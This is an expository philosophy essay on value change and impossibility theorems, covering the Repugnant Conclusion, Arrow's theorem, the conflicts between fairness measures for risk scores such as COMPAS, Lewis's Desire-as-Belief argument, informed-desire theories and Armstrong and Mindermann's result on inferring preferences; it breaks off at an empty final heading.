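In *What Should We Agree on about the Repugnant Conclusion?* (Zuber, Venkatesh and colleagues, 2021), 29 philosophers, economists and others agreed that a theory of population ethics can be adequate even if it implies the Repugnant Conclusion. They also agreed that the number of plausible principles that imply it is no reason to doubt that ethics exists or is coherent, and that a theory's other properties matter too and may prove decisive. They did not say whether the Repugnant Conclusion is true, or whether avoiding it counts in a theory's favour.

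They also disagreed about why their three points were correct. Some took the impossibility theorems as strong arguments for the Repugnant Conclusion, and some thought, like Huemer, that the intuition against it is unreliable. Others doubted that "a life barely worth living" is clear enough for anyone to evaluate the conclusion. Others stressed that the larger population might be too large ever to exist, so a theory could imply the Repugnant Conclusion without ever recommending anything repugnant. Every signatory accepted at least one of the arguments in the statement, and some rejected one or more of the others.

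The signatories also quoted Parfit, the most prominent opponent of the Repugnant Conclusion, who late in his career called some of his earlier reasoning about it a "mistake". He explained that "We cannot justifiably reject strong arguments merely by claiming that their conclusions are implausible". Although he had changed his mind about method, his 2016 paper was still looking for a way to avoid the conclusion, and Zuber and colleagues add that he might never have agreed with their three points. Tännsjö (2020), in *Why Derek Parfit Had Reasons to Accept the Repugnant Conclusion*, thinks that Parfit searched in vain.

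People who disagree about population ethics may still be able to agree on policy. Arrhenius, Budolfson and Spears point out in *Does Climate Change Policy Depend Importantly on Population Ethics?* (2020) that all the rival theories might favour the same policy, given the actual facts of climate change. Governments could then choose that policy without knowing which of Arrhenius's conditions is false. Whether the theories do agree is partly an empirical question, so the theorem cannot settle it.

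### Arrow's theorem and missing information

Arrow wanted a rule for combining individual rankings of at least three options into a social ranking. The rule had to work whatever rankings people have, follow any unanimous preference, and compare two options only by how individuals rank those two. Adler's unanimity rule meets these conditions but leaves some pairs of options uncompared, whereas Arrow required a rule that compares every pair. He also ruled out dictatorship, in which one individual's strict preferences always prevail. Arrow proved that no rule that always produces a transitive ranking meets all these conditions.

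The standard reply is to give the rule more information. Suppose one plan would give two people welfare levels of 9 and 3, and another would give them 5 each. From their rankings we learn only that they disagree. Amartya Sen showed in 1970 that measuring how strongly each person prefers something does not help if we can't compare one person's welfare with another's. If we can, several rules become available. We can add up welfare, which favours the first plan by 12 to 10, or look to the worst-off person, which favours the second by 5 to 3. Critics of the theorem can therefore avoid the impossibility, but they still have to argue about distribution to choose between these rules. The same reply fails in population ethics because, as Arrhenius points out, his theorem holds even if we know everyone's welfare completely and can compare it between people.

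### Fairness in risk scores

COMPAS is a program that some American courts have used to estimate how likely defendants are to reoffend. Julia Angwin and colleagues at the news organisation ProPublica reported in *Machine Bias* (2016) on its scores for more than 7,000 people arrested in Broward County, Florida. Among defendants who did not reoffend within two years, COMPAS had rated 44.9 per cent of the black defendants as medium or high risk, but 23.5 per cent of the white ones. Northpointe, the company that sold the program, replied that a rating meant much the same for both groups. Among defendants rated medium or high risk, 63 per cent of the black defendants and 59 per cent of the white ones reoffended.

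Each side had correct figures and a plausible idea of fairness. ProPublica was looking at the false-positive rate (FPR), the share of people who do not reoffend but whom the program flags as risky. Northpointe was looking at the positive predictive value (PPV), the share of flagged people who do reoffend. Alexandra Chouldechova, in *Fair Prediction with Disparate Impact* (2017), connected these two numbers with the false-negative rate (FNR), the share of reoffenders whom the program fails to flag, and the base rate *p*, the share of the whole group that reoffends:

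FPR = *p*/(1 − *p*) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

Suppose a program that predicts reoffending has a positive predictive value of 0.8 and a false-negative rate of 0.2 in each of two groups of 1,000 people. In the first group the base rate is 0.5, so 500 people reoffend and the program flags 400 of them. Those 400 must be 80 per cent of everyone it flags, so it also flags 100 of the 500 people who do not reoffend, a false-positive rate of 0.20. In the second group the base rate is 0.2, so 200 people reoffend and the program flags 160 of them. It also flags 40 of the 800 people who do not reoffend, a false-positive rate of 0.05. People who do not reoffend are therefore four times as likely to be flagged in the first group as in the second.

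The equation follows from the definitions of the four rates, so no program can get around it. If base rates differ, a program that catches some reoffenders can equalise the other three rates only if it never flags anyone wrongly. Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan proved a similar result in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (2016) for programs that give each person a probability instead of a yes or no.

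After this, much of the debate was about which measure to choose. Brian Hedden, in *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness* (2021), argued that unequal error rates need not be unfair. In a simplified version of his example, everyone in one room has a coin with a 60 per cent chance of landing heads, and everyone in another room has a coin with a 40 per cent chance. The best possible forecaster predicts heads for everyone in the first room and tails for everyone in the second. Every coin that lands tails in the first room is then a false positive, and the second room has no false positives. Hedden thinks the forecaster has treated nobody unfairly. Deborah Hellman, in *Measuring Algorithmic Fairness* (2020), defends the relevance of error rates. She argues that predictive value bears on what a judge should believe about a defendant, but fairness also concerns how the judge should treat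 him, and the balance between false positives and false negatives matters to that treatment.

Defendants also differ from coins because institutions partly produce their base rates. Police may arrest people in one neighbourhood for things they overlook in another, so a higher base rate of arrests does not necessarily show a higher rate of crime. In *Escaping the Impossibility of Fairness* (2022), Ben Green proposes that reformers address the inequalities behind the base rates and the harm that a bad rating does. If a high score led to help with housing instead of jail, a false positive would do much less harm. Another way to reduce the conflict is to require only approximate equality. Andrew Bell and colleagues found in *The Possibility of Fairness* (2023) that many models can nearly satisfy several measures at once when base rates do not differ too much, though someone still has to decide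 how closely each measure must be satisfied.

Officials who want to use such programs still have to choose the measure themselves. In 2025 Lighthouse Reports, *MIT Technology Review* and the Dutch newspaper *Trouw* described how Amsterdam had tried to build a fair program for detecting errors in welfare applications. The city did not want the program to wrongly flag members of any group more often than others. An early version wrongly flagged migrants too often. Engineers adjusted the training data, but in a trial on real applications the program wrongly flagged Dutch nationals and women more often, and the city abandoned it. An advisory council that included welfare recipients had opposed the whole project. Its members objected to the city scoring applicants at all, and no comparison of error rates could settle that disagreement.

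Nobody who accepts the three proofs still searches for a population theory that meets Arrhenius's five conditions, a voting rule that meets Arrow's, or a fallible risk score that equalises every rate between groups with different base rates. Arrow's theorem came closest to ending the argument as well as the search, because many economists had rejected comparisons of welfare between people as impossible to measure rather than as morally wrong. Those who came to think such comparisons possible could make them without giving up a moral conviction. In population ethics and the COMPAS dispute, most of the conditions reflect things people care about, and people disagree about which matters least. A theorem about value change is therefore more likely to bring agreement if one of its conditions is there only for convenience.

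## Does a theorem show that changing one's values is not a kind of learning?

If desiring something were the same as believing it good, a good change of values would be a correct change of belief. Our convert would either have found out that obeying God matters more than a career or have been misled into thinking so. Arguing about her would be like arguing over whether a chemistry student has learned the right theory. David Lewis claimed to refute the simplest version of this view in *Desire as Belief* (1988) and again in *Desire as Belief II* (1996).

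Lewis was defending Hume's position that only desire moves us, while belief tells us how to get what we desire. Anti-Humeans think that some beliefs, especially beliefs about what is good, can move us too, or at least rationally require us to have matching desires. Lewis offers a case on their behalf, in which a philosophy department has to appoint either Neiss, your affable old friend, or Meane, who is disagreeable but slightly better at philosophy. You vote for Meane because you believe this appointment would be good. An anti-Humean thinks your belief overcame your desire to appoint Neiss. Lewis replies that you also had a "cold" desire to hire the best candidate, which moved you.

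Both descriptions fit your vote equally well, so the case can't settle the dispute. Lewis therefore turned the anti-Humean's claim into an equation and tested it against decision theory.

### The argument

Imagine the convert at twenty-nine, when she does not yet know whether she will join the congregation. Let A be the claim that she joins and G the claim that her joining would be good. V(A) is how strongly she desires to join, on a scale from 0 to 1, and P(G) is how probable she thinks G is. The argument in Lewis's second paper needs four assumptions:

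- Desire-as-Belief: a rational person's V(A) equals her P(G), whatever evidence she has.
- Invariance: learning that A is true does not change V(A).
- Conditionalisation: when a rational person gets evidence, she rules out the cases it excludes and raises the probabilities of the others in proportion.
- Fixed content: G is the same claim before and after she gets the evidence.

Desire-as-Belief implies that her desire to join equals P(G) now, and would equal P(G given A) if she learned that she was going to join. Invariance implies that the two desires are equal. So P(G) must equal P(G given A), which means A and G are independent, and learning one would not change how probable she thinks the other is. They must also stay independent whatever else she learns.

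Suppose she starts with four equally likely cases, and then a friend who knows whether A and G are true tells her only that at least one of them is true.

| Case | Probability before | Probability after |
|---|---|---|
| She joins, and joining would be good | 1/4 | 1/3 |
| She joins, and joining would not be good | 1/4 | 1/3 |
| She does not join, but joining would be good | 1/4 | 1/3 |
| She does not join, and joining would not be good | 1/4 | 0 |

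Before the friend speaks, G has probability 1/2, both on its own and given A, so the two claims are independent. Afterwards, three cases remain. G is true in two of them, so its probability is 2/3. She joins in two of them, and G is true in one of those, so its probability given A is still 1/2. Desire-as-Belief implies that she should now desire to join to degree 2/3, and that this should fall to 1/2 if she learns that she will join, whereas Invariance implies that it should not fall.

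The drop makes sense as a change of belief. The friend's message is evidence for G because G would make it true. If she learns that she will join, that alone makes the message true, and she no longer has any reason to think G more likely than before.

Hájek and Pettit (2004), in *Desire Beyond Belief*, point out that requiring desire to match belief only roughly doesn't help, because the gap can be large. If A and G are independent and each starts with a probability of 10 per cent, the same message raises the probability of G to about 53 per cent, while the probability of G given A stays at 10 per cent. The argument does not apply to people who are already certain about A or about G, but a theory of rational desire that only worked for them would be of little use. Lewis's first proof, which he later called "needlessly complicated", reached the same conclusion using evidence that changes the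 probabilities of claims without making any of them certain.

Invariance is the least obvious of the four assumptions, and Lewis argued for it. In the decision theory he used, which Richard Jeffrey developed, the desirability of A is an average over the ways A could come true, weighted by how likely each is given A. Learning A doesn't change these weights, so the desirability of A could change only if the value of some fully described way for A to come true changed. But Lewis argued that a full description includes what is good, and that this fixes the value. He imagined a case where pain was the only good and everyone was about to suffer forever. He had to say that this would be good, although he thought there was almost no chance of pain being good.

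The proof doesn't depend on what "good" means. Bradley and Stefánsson (2016), in *Desire, Expectation, and Invariance*, note that G could equally be the claim that joining would satisfy the woman's considered desires. If the argument works, it is a problem both for people who think value depends on our desires and for those who think it doesn't.

### Being sure that something is good, and thinking it very good

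In *Desire, belief and expectation*, Broome (1991) rejects Desire-as-Belief and thinks that neither Humeans nor anti-Humeans need it. In his view, how much a rational person desires something equals its expected goodness, which is like expected utility but with each outcome's goodness in place of its utility.

This avoids the contradiction. Suppose a good outcome has value 1 and any other outcome has value 0, and let G now be the claim that the outcome is good. The expected goodness of joining is then the probability of G given A. In the table, this probability is 1/2 both before and after the friend speaks, so her desire does not have to be both 2/3 and 1/2.

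Bradley and Stefánsson have a separate argument against Desire-as-Belief that needs neither Invariance nor any rule for handling evidence. Suppose your friends Ann and Bob fall overboard. You are 95 per cent sure that saving Ann would be good, and you think saving both would be about twice as desirable as saving Ann, so you would be indifferent between saving Ann for certain and an even chance of saving both or neither. Desire-as-Belief then implies that you are about 190 per cent sure that saving both would be good. If six friends fell in, and saving all six were six times as desirable as saving one, you could be at most one-sixth sure that saving any particular friend would be good.

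Someone who had pulled Ann out of the water would still go to great lengths to save Bob, and this hardly seems irrational. That counts against the view that saving both is only slightly more desirable than saving one. The equation fails because it uses one number for both how sure we are that something is good and how good we think it is, whereas Broome's version separates the two.

Lewis considered a version in which the desire for A equals the probability, given A, that something objectively good happens. Campbell (2017), in *Against Lewis on ‘Desire as Belief’*, reports that Lewis called it "comparatively simple and unproblematic" and did not try to refute it. Lewis did complain that it was not the right form of anti-Humeanism. Campbell takes his reason to be that this version implies that all rational people ultimately want the same thing, whereas the anti-Humeans Lewis had in mind allow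 equally rational and well-informed people to want different things.

Expected goodness also has difficulties. Nissan-Rozen (2015), in *A triviality result for the "desire by necessity" thesis*, proves that Broome's thesis and three other reasonable conditions can hold together only in trivial cases. Anyone who uses expected goodness to describe moral learning therefore has to give up one of those conditions.

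### Does getting what we want change how much we want it?

Bradley and Stefánsson also reject Invariance. On the usual interpretation of Jeffrey's theory, the desirability of a claim is its news value, or how much you would welcome hearing that it was true. Suppose surviving the day is 100 points better for you than dying. If your chances are even, the news that you will survive is worth 50 and the news that you will die is worth −50. If you are 99 per cent sure of surviving, news of survival is worth only 1 and news of death −99. Once you are certain of surviving, hearing that you will survive is worth nothing. Economists often measure desire by what a person would give up to get something, and that amount also falls to zero once she knows she has it.

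The gap between surviving and dying stays at 100 points throughout, so only the zero point of the scale moves and your ranking of the two never changes. Bradley and Stefánsson therefore think that someone who believes in objective goodness can give up Invariance without accepting that things get worse as they become more likely.

They also find a weakness in Lewis's defence of Invariance. A description that is complete in every respect must include whether its own truth would be good. Accepting that rain tomorrow would be good does not commit anyone to believing in such self-evaluating claims. But Lewis was not alone in assuming Invariance. Stefánsson notes in *Desires, beliefs and conditional desirability* that Jeffrey and James Joyce both accepted a thesis that implies it in their influential books on decision theory.

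The case for rejecting Invariance is convincing for news value but less convincing for what people care about. A mother who learns that her child has survived an operation stops hoping for the child's survival and would do nothing more to bring it about, but she doesn't care about it any less. Value change concerns this kind of caring, and something like Invariance still seems right for "desire" in that sense.

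In *Desire-as-belief revisited*, Bradley and List (2009) show how to keep Desire-as-Belief. They divide the description of each possible world into two parts, one for the ordinary facts and one for the facts about what is good or ought to be. If a person treats the two parts as independent, learning ordinary facts never changes her beliefs about value, and Desire-as-Belief and Invariance can both hold. The friend's message mixes a fact about what she will do with a claim about what would be good, so it is not ordinary evidence in this sense. Bradley and List think Desire-as-Belief is most defensible when A is a complete description of the ordinary facts.

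This construction is a problem for anyone who thinks that we learn what to value from experience. It implies that if the convert had complete factual descriptions of a life in the congregation and a life outside it, no further ordinary fact could help her learn which was better. She could learn that only from evidence about value itself.

She might instead think that some facts are evidence of what is good, such as the reactions of people she trusts. Then the two parts are not independent, and Bradley and List would give up Invariance. They give the analogy of an athlete who is good at the high jump and poor at sprinting. The athlete would like athletic merit to depend mostly on jumping, but if she learned that she was going to sprint well, she might prefer it to depend mostly on sprinting. Humeans have a simpler response, since they can keep Invariance, allow that facts may be evidence about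 value, and drop Desire-as-Belief.

In *David Hume, David Lewis, and decision theory*, Byrne and Hájek (1997) prove a stronger version of Lewis's result but suggest several ways for the anti-Humean to escape it. One is to replace Jeffrey's measure with that of causal decision theory, which evaluates an act by what it would bring about and ignores what it is merely evidence for. Bradley and Stefánsson use Newcomb's problem, the standard illustration of causal decision theory, to show that Invariance fails for causal value. In this problem, a closed box contains a million dollars if a reliable predictor expected you to take only that box, and nothing otherwise. You may also take an open box containing a thousand. If you think the million is as likely to be there as not, the causal value of taking both boxes is 501,000 dollars. Once you learn that you will take both, you can be almost sure that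 the closed box is empty, and the value falls to little more than a thousand.

Lewis had reason not to welcome this, even though he was a causal decision theorist. Hájek and Pettit explain that he used causal value only for deciding what to do, and Jeffrey's measure for how desirable a state of affairs is. Winning a million dollars, for example, is desirable even for someone who can't do anything to bring it about. In any case, the causal version of Desire-as-Belief fails in the example of Ann and Bob.

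Byrne and Hájek also suggest that Lewis refuted only a claim about extremely idealised agents. Real people do not have exact probabilities for everything, so we need not expect them to follow the conditionalisation rule perfectly. The claim could therefore still be true of ordinary moral learners, but, awkwardly, someone who became perfectly rational could no longer desire things exactly as much as she believed them good.

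### If "good" changes its meaning

Hájek and Pettit drop the remaining assumption, that G is the same claim throughout. Suppose the woman means "I approve of joining" when she says "joining would be good". When her state of mind changes, the sentence can express a different claim, as "I am here" does when the speaker moves. Her desire at each moment could then match the probability of the claim the sentence expresses at that moment, even though no single claim's probability matches her desires over time.

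Lewis had anticipated this reply and wrote that "no anti-Humean should celebrate such an easy victory". For almost any strength of desire, some claim has a matching probability, and nothing guarantees that this is the claim that joining is objectively good. Hájek and Pettit answer that an easy victory is still a victory, and that several established ethical theories make "good" or "right" depend on the speaker's state of mind.

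But if by "good" she means what she approves of at the time, her judgement at thirty-five does not contradict her judgement at twenty-nine. She has not corrected a mistake, so it is hard to see what she has learned. Hájek and Pettit discuss the same problem for two people who disagree. They suggest that if people assume their minds work alike, a difference in attitudes is a sign that at least one of them formed an attitude in the wrong way. This suggests that the convert formed an attitude in the wrong way either before she joined or afterwards, but her family and her congregation already disagree about which.

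Their proposal about "right" is more useful here. Suppose an act is right for a person if it has the highest expected goodness according to her own probabilities. Then which acts are right for her depends on her evidence, but what is good need not depend on it, so she can be wrong about what is good and find out that she was.

### Work since 2016

Russell and Hawthorne (2016), in *General Dynamic Triviality Theorems* (Jeffrey Russell, not the logician who proved the barrier theorems), reduce Lewis's arguments to the assumptions they need. Some replies to Lewis fail because they attack unnecessary assumptions. Russell and Hawthorne also find parallel results for principles that have nothing to do with value. One such principle is that, given that A is probable, you should be more confident in A than in its opposite. This sounds undeniable, but it too has unacceptable consequences in the standard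 framework. Nobody concludes from this that people can't learn what is probable, so Lewis's result is weak evidence that they can't learn what is good.

Campbell accepts Invariance and argues that Lewis begs the question by treating A and G as two separate claims. Let H be the claim that something good obtains. It would trivially be good for H to be true and not good for it to be false, so by Desire-as-Belief H has desirability 1 and its negation 0. From this and Lewis's own averaging rule, Campbell derives that the probability of "A is good" always equals the probability of H given A. That probability is already conditional on A, so learning A cannot change it, which guarantees the required independence.

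However, Lewis had argued in the 1970s that no claim can have a probability that always matches a conditional probability in this way. Campbell acknowledges this, but replies that an objection based on Lewis's work would be a different argument from the one he is answering, and that the earlier results are controversial. But if "joining would be good" is an ordinary claim, true in some cases and false in others, it seems the friend can still say that at least one of A and G is true, and the numbers in the table again fail to match. Campbell's defence therefore seems to require that "joining would be good" is not an ordinary claim. That would be unwelcome to anyone who hoped to learn in the ordinary way whether it is true.

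Other recent work is about psychology. In papers and a book published between 2017 and 2021, Alex Gregory defended the view that desires are a kind of belief about normative reasons, the considerations that count in favour of doing something. *Desire-as-belief and evidence sensitivity* (McCormack 2023) discusses this view and whether desires respond to evidence as beliefs do. Often they seem not to, as when a smoker is convinced by every study she reads but wants a cigarette as much as ever. Lewis's theorem does not apply to her case, because it concerns what a rational person's desires would be like.

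### Learning what is good

Lewis refuted at most the claim that desire equals the probability of a fixed claim about goodness, and only for people who accept Invariance. An anti-Humean can still think that beliefs about the good rationally require desires, with expected goodness determining how strong those desires should be. Lewis's own aim in the first paper was to defend Humeanism "against one sort of opponent", which describes the result better than the stronger readings some philosophers gave it. Campbell quotes Ruth Weintraub's view that the argument "entails subjectivism about ethics", and Graham Oddie thought that, if sound, it came as close to refuting realism about value as any argument could.

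Proving Desire-as-Belief would not have refuted Humeans either. Bradley and Stefánsson point out that Humeans such as Michael Smith allow that certain beliefs may make it irrational to lack certain desires. These Humeans deny only that anyone who has the beliefs must have the desires. People are often irrational, so they could have the beliefs without the desires.

Humeans and anti-Humeans can both accept Broome's equation because their disagreement is about where the goodness of an outcome comes from. Suppose the convert's desire for a life of obedience rises from 2 to 8. An anti-Humean might say that such a life has goodness 10 if obedience matters more than a career and 0 if it doesn't, and that she used to think it 20 per cent likely that obedience matters more and now thinks it 80 per cent likely. If so, she has changed her mind about a question that has an answer. A Humean might say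 that the life's goodness for her depends on what she wants, and that it rose from 2 to 8 because her wants changed. Both descriptions give the same numbers and predict the same choices.

The anti-Humean's description at least lets us say what learning would require. To go from 20 to 80 per cent confidence that obedience matters more than a career by conditionalisation, she needs evidence that is sixteen times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false. Two years of patient answers might provide such evidence, but isolation and exhaustion do not, since they could have made her equally sure of the opposite.

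But to work out whether they did, we have to say which experiences are more likely if obedience matters more. Suppose she felt a deep peace whenever she prayed with the congregation. One observer thinks people tend to feel peace when they have found what matters, so he counts her peace as strong evidence. Another thinks giving up responsibility for one's life feels peaceful whether or not it is a good idea, so he doesn't count it as evidence at all. Both can accept Lewis's proof and Broome's equation, agree about everything that happened to her, and still disagree about whether she learned anything.

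## Can a formal method find out what a person really values?

Suppose the convert has true values underneath her mistakes, moods and habits. Then her conversion was an improvement if it brought what she cares about closer to those values, and a corruption if it did the opposite. Philosophers have tried to define a person's true values as what she would want if she knew more. Economists have tried to recover them by removing the errors from her choices, and computer scientists have asked whether watching her could ever reveal them.

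### What a better-informed person would want

Sobel (2009), in *Subjectivism and Idealization*, mentions a woman who desperately wants to marry her high-school sweetheart, unaware that they are incompatible, and someone who has no wish to eat pineapple but would love it if he tried it. Their current desires are a poor guide to what would benefit them, and the desires they would have with better information seem a better one.

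Richard Brandt proposed in 1979 that a desire is rational if it would survive repeated, vivid exposure to the relevant facts. If a smoker's craving would fade once she had pictured her damaged lungs often and clearly enough, the craving is irrational by this test. Peter Railton proposed in 1986 that what is good for someone is what a fully informed version of him, thinking about his actual situation, would want him to want. Railton's example is a sick traveller who craves milk, not knowing that he is dehydrated and that milk will make him worse. If he knew, he would want himself to want clear fluids. Railton's test uses what the informed self would want for the actual self, rather than what he would want for himself, because their needs can differ. Someone who knew every street in a city would have no use for a map, but he would want his uninformed self to carry one.

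These accounts connect a person's good to her own motives. Don Loeb points out in *Full-Information Theories of Individual Good* (1995) that without that connection, she could ask why she should take any interest in her own good.

Despite this attraction, Sobel (1994) called the approach unworkable in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being*. Gwern reconstructs his argument in *Against utilitarianism*, a post on LessWrong. An ideal judge has to know what each possible life is like, and she can learn some of this only by living it. Suppose she lives the lives one after another and remembers them all. An orphan who grew up in a monastery has no conception of life outside, so a judge who remembers working as a cook cannot experience the monastery as he does. Suppose instead that she forgets each life before starting the next and recovers all her memories at the end. She then remembers how the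 monastery seemed to a monk and how it seemed to a cook, and the two judgements may conflict. She needs a further standpoint to weigh them, and there may be more than one.

Connie Rosati made a related objection in 1995. She doubted that an actual person would recognise the fully informed person's judgements as authoritative (quoted in Fumagalli, 2025, *A Defence of Informed Preference Satisfaction Theories of Welfare*). For example, the convert at twenty-nine might regard a fully informed being who remembered a thousand lives as a stranger.

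Gwern replies to Sobel that the ideal judge need not be infallible, since any way of judging lives will go wrong somewhere. One commenter adds that a theory of well-being may leave some lives unranked, just as a definition of baldness need not classify every head. Leaving lives unranked is reasonable for close calls, but it is less satisfactory if they are the lives before and after a major value change, because those are the ones we wanted to compare.

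David Enoch asked in 2005 why people who think our desires make things good for us should care whether those desires are informed. He compared informing our desires to putting fresh batteries in a watch, which we do so that it will match the real time. If the watch's reading determined the time, any reading would be right and the batteries wouldn't matter. Sobel answered in 2009 that informed desires have authority because they respond to what an option is really like. He gave the example of a careful test to find someone's favourite ice cream, in which the taster cleans his palate between flavours and tries them in different orders. The test makes sure he knows how each flavour tastes, without assuming that there is a correct favourite.

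The comparison works because tasting ice cream barely changes the taster. Information about how to live can change people more deeply, as it did the sociable man who read about a death and stopped enjoying company. If full information had effects like this, the informed person would have different values, and we would need a reason to call those values truer than the person's original ones.

Shemmer (2011), in *Full Information, Well-Being, and Reasonable Desires*, adds to Railton's account the restriction that a person's informed self cannot reasonably want her to have a desire that would be irrational for her to have. We must therefore specify how she could rationally acquire the desire. As a result, what her informed self can want for her depends on what information it could reliably convey to her.

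Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004) applies a similar idea to everyone at once. He proposed that a powerful AI should do what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster and were more like the people they wish they were, to the extent that their wishes would then agree. Such an AI would optimise one privileged set of values, the extrapolated ones. Yudkowsky allowed that extrapolated wishes might conflict, but his proposal assumes there is at least a rough answer to what people would want after extrapolation. If one fully informed version of the convert would stay in the congregation and another would leave, the AI would have to ignore the matter or find some other way to choose between them.

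### Removing the errors from choices

Economists have difficulty inferring people's preferences from their choices when those choices depend on things that seem irrelevant. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, describe an experiment in which some students chose between a coffee mug and various sums of money. Others received the mug first and said at what prices they would sell it. The median valuation was $3.12 among the choosers and $7.12 among the sellers, although everyone would leave with either a mug or money. In another experiment, workers choosing a snack for delivery a week later were more likely to pick an unhealthy one if they chose in the late afternoon, when most of them were probably hungrier.

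A common remedy is to treat such inconsistencies as mistakes and work out what the person would have chosen without them. The philosopher Daniel Hausman called this "preference purification". Cass Sunstein and Richard Thaler rely on it when they recommend "nudges", changes in how options are presented that are meant to make people better off by their own judgement.

Han Bleichrodt, Jose Luis Pinto-Prades and Peter Wakker proposed a numerical method in 2001. A doctor must choose a treatment for an unconscious patient who once answered a survey about hypothetical treatments. From her answers, the doctor estimates the extra weight she gives to losses and removes it. Suppose a treatment is equally likely to raise her health by 6 points or lower it by 4, and her answers imply that she counts losses double. Without the correction, the treatment is worth 0.5 × 6 − 2 × 0.5 × 4 = −1, so she would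 refuse it. With the correction, it is worth 3 − 2 = 1, so the doctor goes ahead. But losing health she already has may really matter more to her than gaining health, in which case the doctor has mistaken one of her values for an error and removed it.

Infante and colleagues object that purification assumes an inner rational agent, with consistent preferences, trapped in a shell of psychological quirks. They imagine Joe, an ordinary man who is more likely to take cream cake in a cafeteria if it is displayed prominently. They then imagine someone just like Joe except that he has Einstein's intelligence, a supercomputer's memory, Gandhi's self-control and all published information. There is little reason to think that the cake's position would make no difference to him. If seeing the cake makes him want it more, he has made no reasoning mistake that greater intelligence could correct.

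They accept that some choices are plainly mistakes, such as paying more than necessary for identical electricity. Price ranks those options regardless of what anyone thinks, but nothing comparable ranks an apple and a chocolate bar.

According to *Preference purification in behavioural welfare economics*, economists who infer welfare from inconsistent choices differ mainly over which of two axioms they use. The first is that what is good for someone does not depend on the context in which she chooses. The second is consumer sovereignty, roughly the principle that her own choices determine what is good for her. The two axioms conflict if a worker choosing a snack for a set hour next Tuesday picks an apple when she chooses after lunch, but chocolate when she chooses in the late afternoon.

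Fumagalli holds that people are well off to the extent that they satisfy the preferences they can form with accurate information and careful judgement. These preferences may be partly inconsistent. He considers it untenable to identify welfare with what people would want if they had complete information and unlimited cognitive abilities. He replies to Infante and colleagues that a preference can be informed and consistent however the person came by it, so nobody has to posit an inner agent who already holds the right preferences. *The Econ within or the Econ above* likewise bases purification on how a person's preferences fit together, without assuming an inner agent who reasons perfectly.

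One method Fumagalli relies on comes from the economists Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel, who count one option as better than another only if the person never chooses the second when the first is available. Suppose a student would always choose a mug over any sum below $3, and any sum above $7 over the mug. Between these amounts, her choice depends on whether she already owns the mug. The method implies that the mug is worth between $3 and $7 to her, and it can't narrow this range unless some of her choices can be shown to rest on a mistake.

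This is a good reply about mugs, because a range is often enough for deciding a policy. But removing an inconsistency can also leave every option as a possible first choice. The stamp collector with circular preferences can become consistent by dropping any one of them, but which stamp she then ranks first depends on which preference she drops. Fumagalli points to experiments in which people who notice such a circle are willing to revise their choices, so she might decide for herself which preference to drop.

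The convert's choices may contain no error to correct. She consistently put her career first at twenty-nine and obedience first at thirty-five, and she may have been well informed both times. To treat either preference as the error, an economist needs a view about which life is better for her. Fumagalli accepts that reconstructing a person's preferences in this way typically depends on evaluative assumptions about welfare.

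### Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem

The doctor could not tell whether her patient's answers reflected a value or an error. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved that this problem arises for all behaviour, however much of it we observe. They were studying inverse reinforcement learning, in which a computer infers what people want from what they do. Researchers in this field usually assume that people choose well apart from random mistakes.

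Armstrong and Mindermann describe a person using three mathematical objects. Her policy, π, specifies what she would do in every possible situation. Her reward function, *R*, represents her values by assigning each action in each situation a number from −1 to 1. Her planner, *p*, turns any reward function into a policy, and includes all her skills, biases and weaknesses. A planner and a reward function explain her behaviour if *p*(*R*) = π. Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer knows her whole policy, to make his task as easy as possible.

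Consider a smoker who lights a cigarette whenever she can. At least four pairs of values and planner fit this behaviour:

| Explanation | Value of smoking | Value of not smoking | Planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contented | 1 | 0 | Takes the action with the higher value |
| Perverse | −1 | 0 | Takes the action with the lower value |
| Mechanical | 0 | 0 | Smokes whatever her values are |
| Addicted | −1 | 0 | Takes the action with the higher value, except when a craving wins |

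Watching her do other things does not rule out the perverse explanation, that she does the opposite of what she wants. If she pulls her hand away from a flame, perhaps she wants to be burned. If she says she enjoys smoking, perhaps that is the answer she least wanted to give.

The theorem is that for every policy and every reward function, some planner turns that reward function into that policy. The proof uses a planner that ignores the reward function and always produces the policy a person actually follows. Everything the person would ever do is therefore compatible with any values.

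*Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, a follow-up post, explains that if two explanations always make the same predictions, no evidence can make one more likely relative to the other. This is harmless when we only want predictions, but someone who wants to help the smoker has to know which explanation is right to decide whether to bring her cigarettes or take them away.

Suppose she values one of these at 1 and the other at −1. If the helper picks the wrong one, she ends up 2 points worse off than if he had picked the right one. If he tosses a coin, she ends up 1 point worse off on average, whichever she prefers, and no other method has a better worst case. Armstrong and Mindermann apply a general theorem of this kind, by Tom Everitt and colleagues, that whatever the helper does, the result is at least half as bad as the worst possible mistake under some possible set of values.

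### Why simplicity does not help

Infinitely many curves pass through any set of data points, and scientists usually prefer a simple one. We might hope to dismiss the perverse smoker by preferring simple explanations too. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the complexity of an explanation by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. No pair can be much simpler than the policy it explains, because a program for the pair becomes a program for the policy when we add one instruction to run the planner on the values. The mechanical pair is close to this minimum because its program contains only the policy, an instruction to follow it regardless of values, and a zero for every value.

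The perverse explanation is almost as simple as the contented one. Let −*p* be the planner that does with any values what *p* would do with the opposite values. Then −*p*(−*R*) = *p*(*R*) for every pair, because the two minus signs cancel. Adding two minus signs to a correct account of a person's values and weaknesses therefore gives an account that fits her behaviour equally well and is hardly any longer, but has every value backwards.

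The length of a program depends on the programming language, and someone could design a language in which a single symbol stood for the correct pair. The result therefore covers only languages in which operations such as inserting a minus sign are short. Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that the correct pair is considerably more complex than the mechanical one, arguing that a realistic account of a person has to state the size of each bias in each situation. For example, irrelevant numbers affect how much people will pay for things, and the effect seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. Even if the conjecture is false, simplicity cannot distinguish her values from their opposites.

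### What would break the tie

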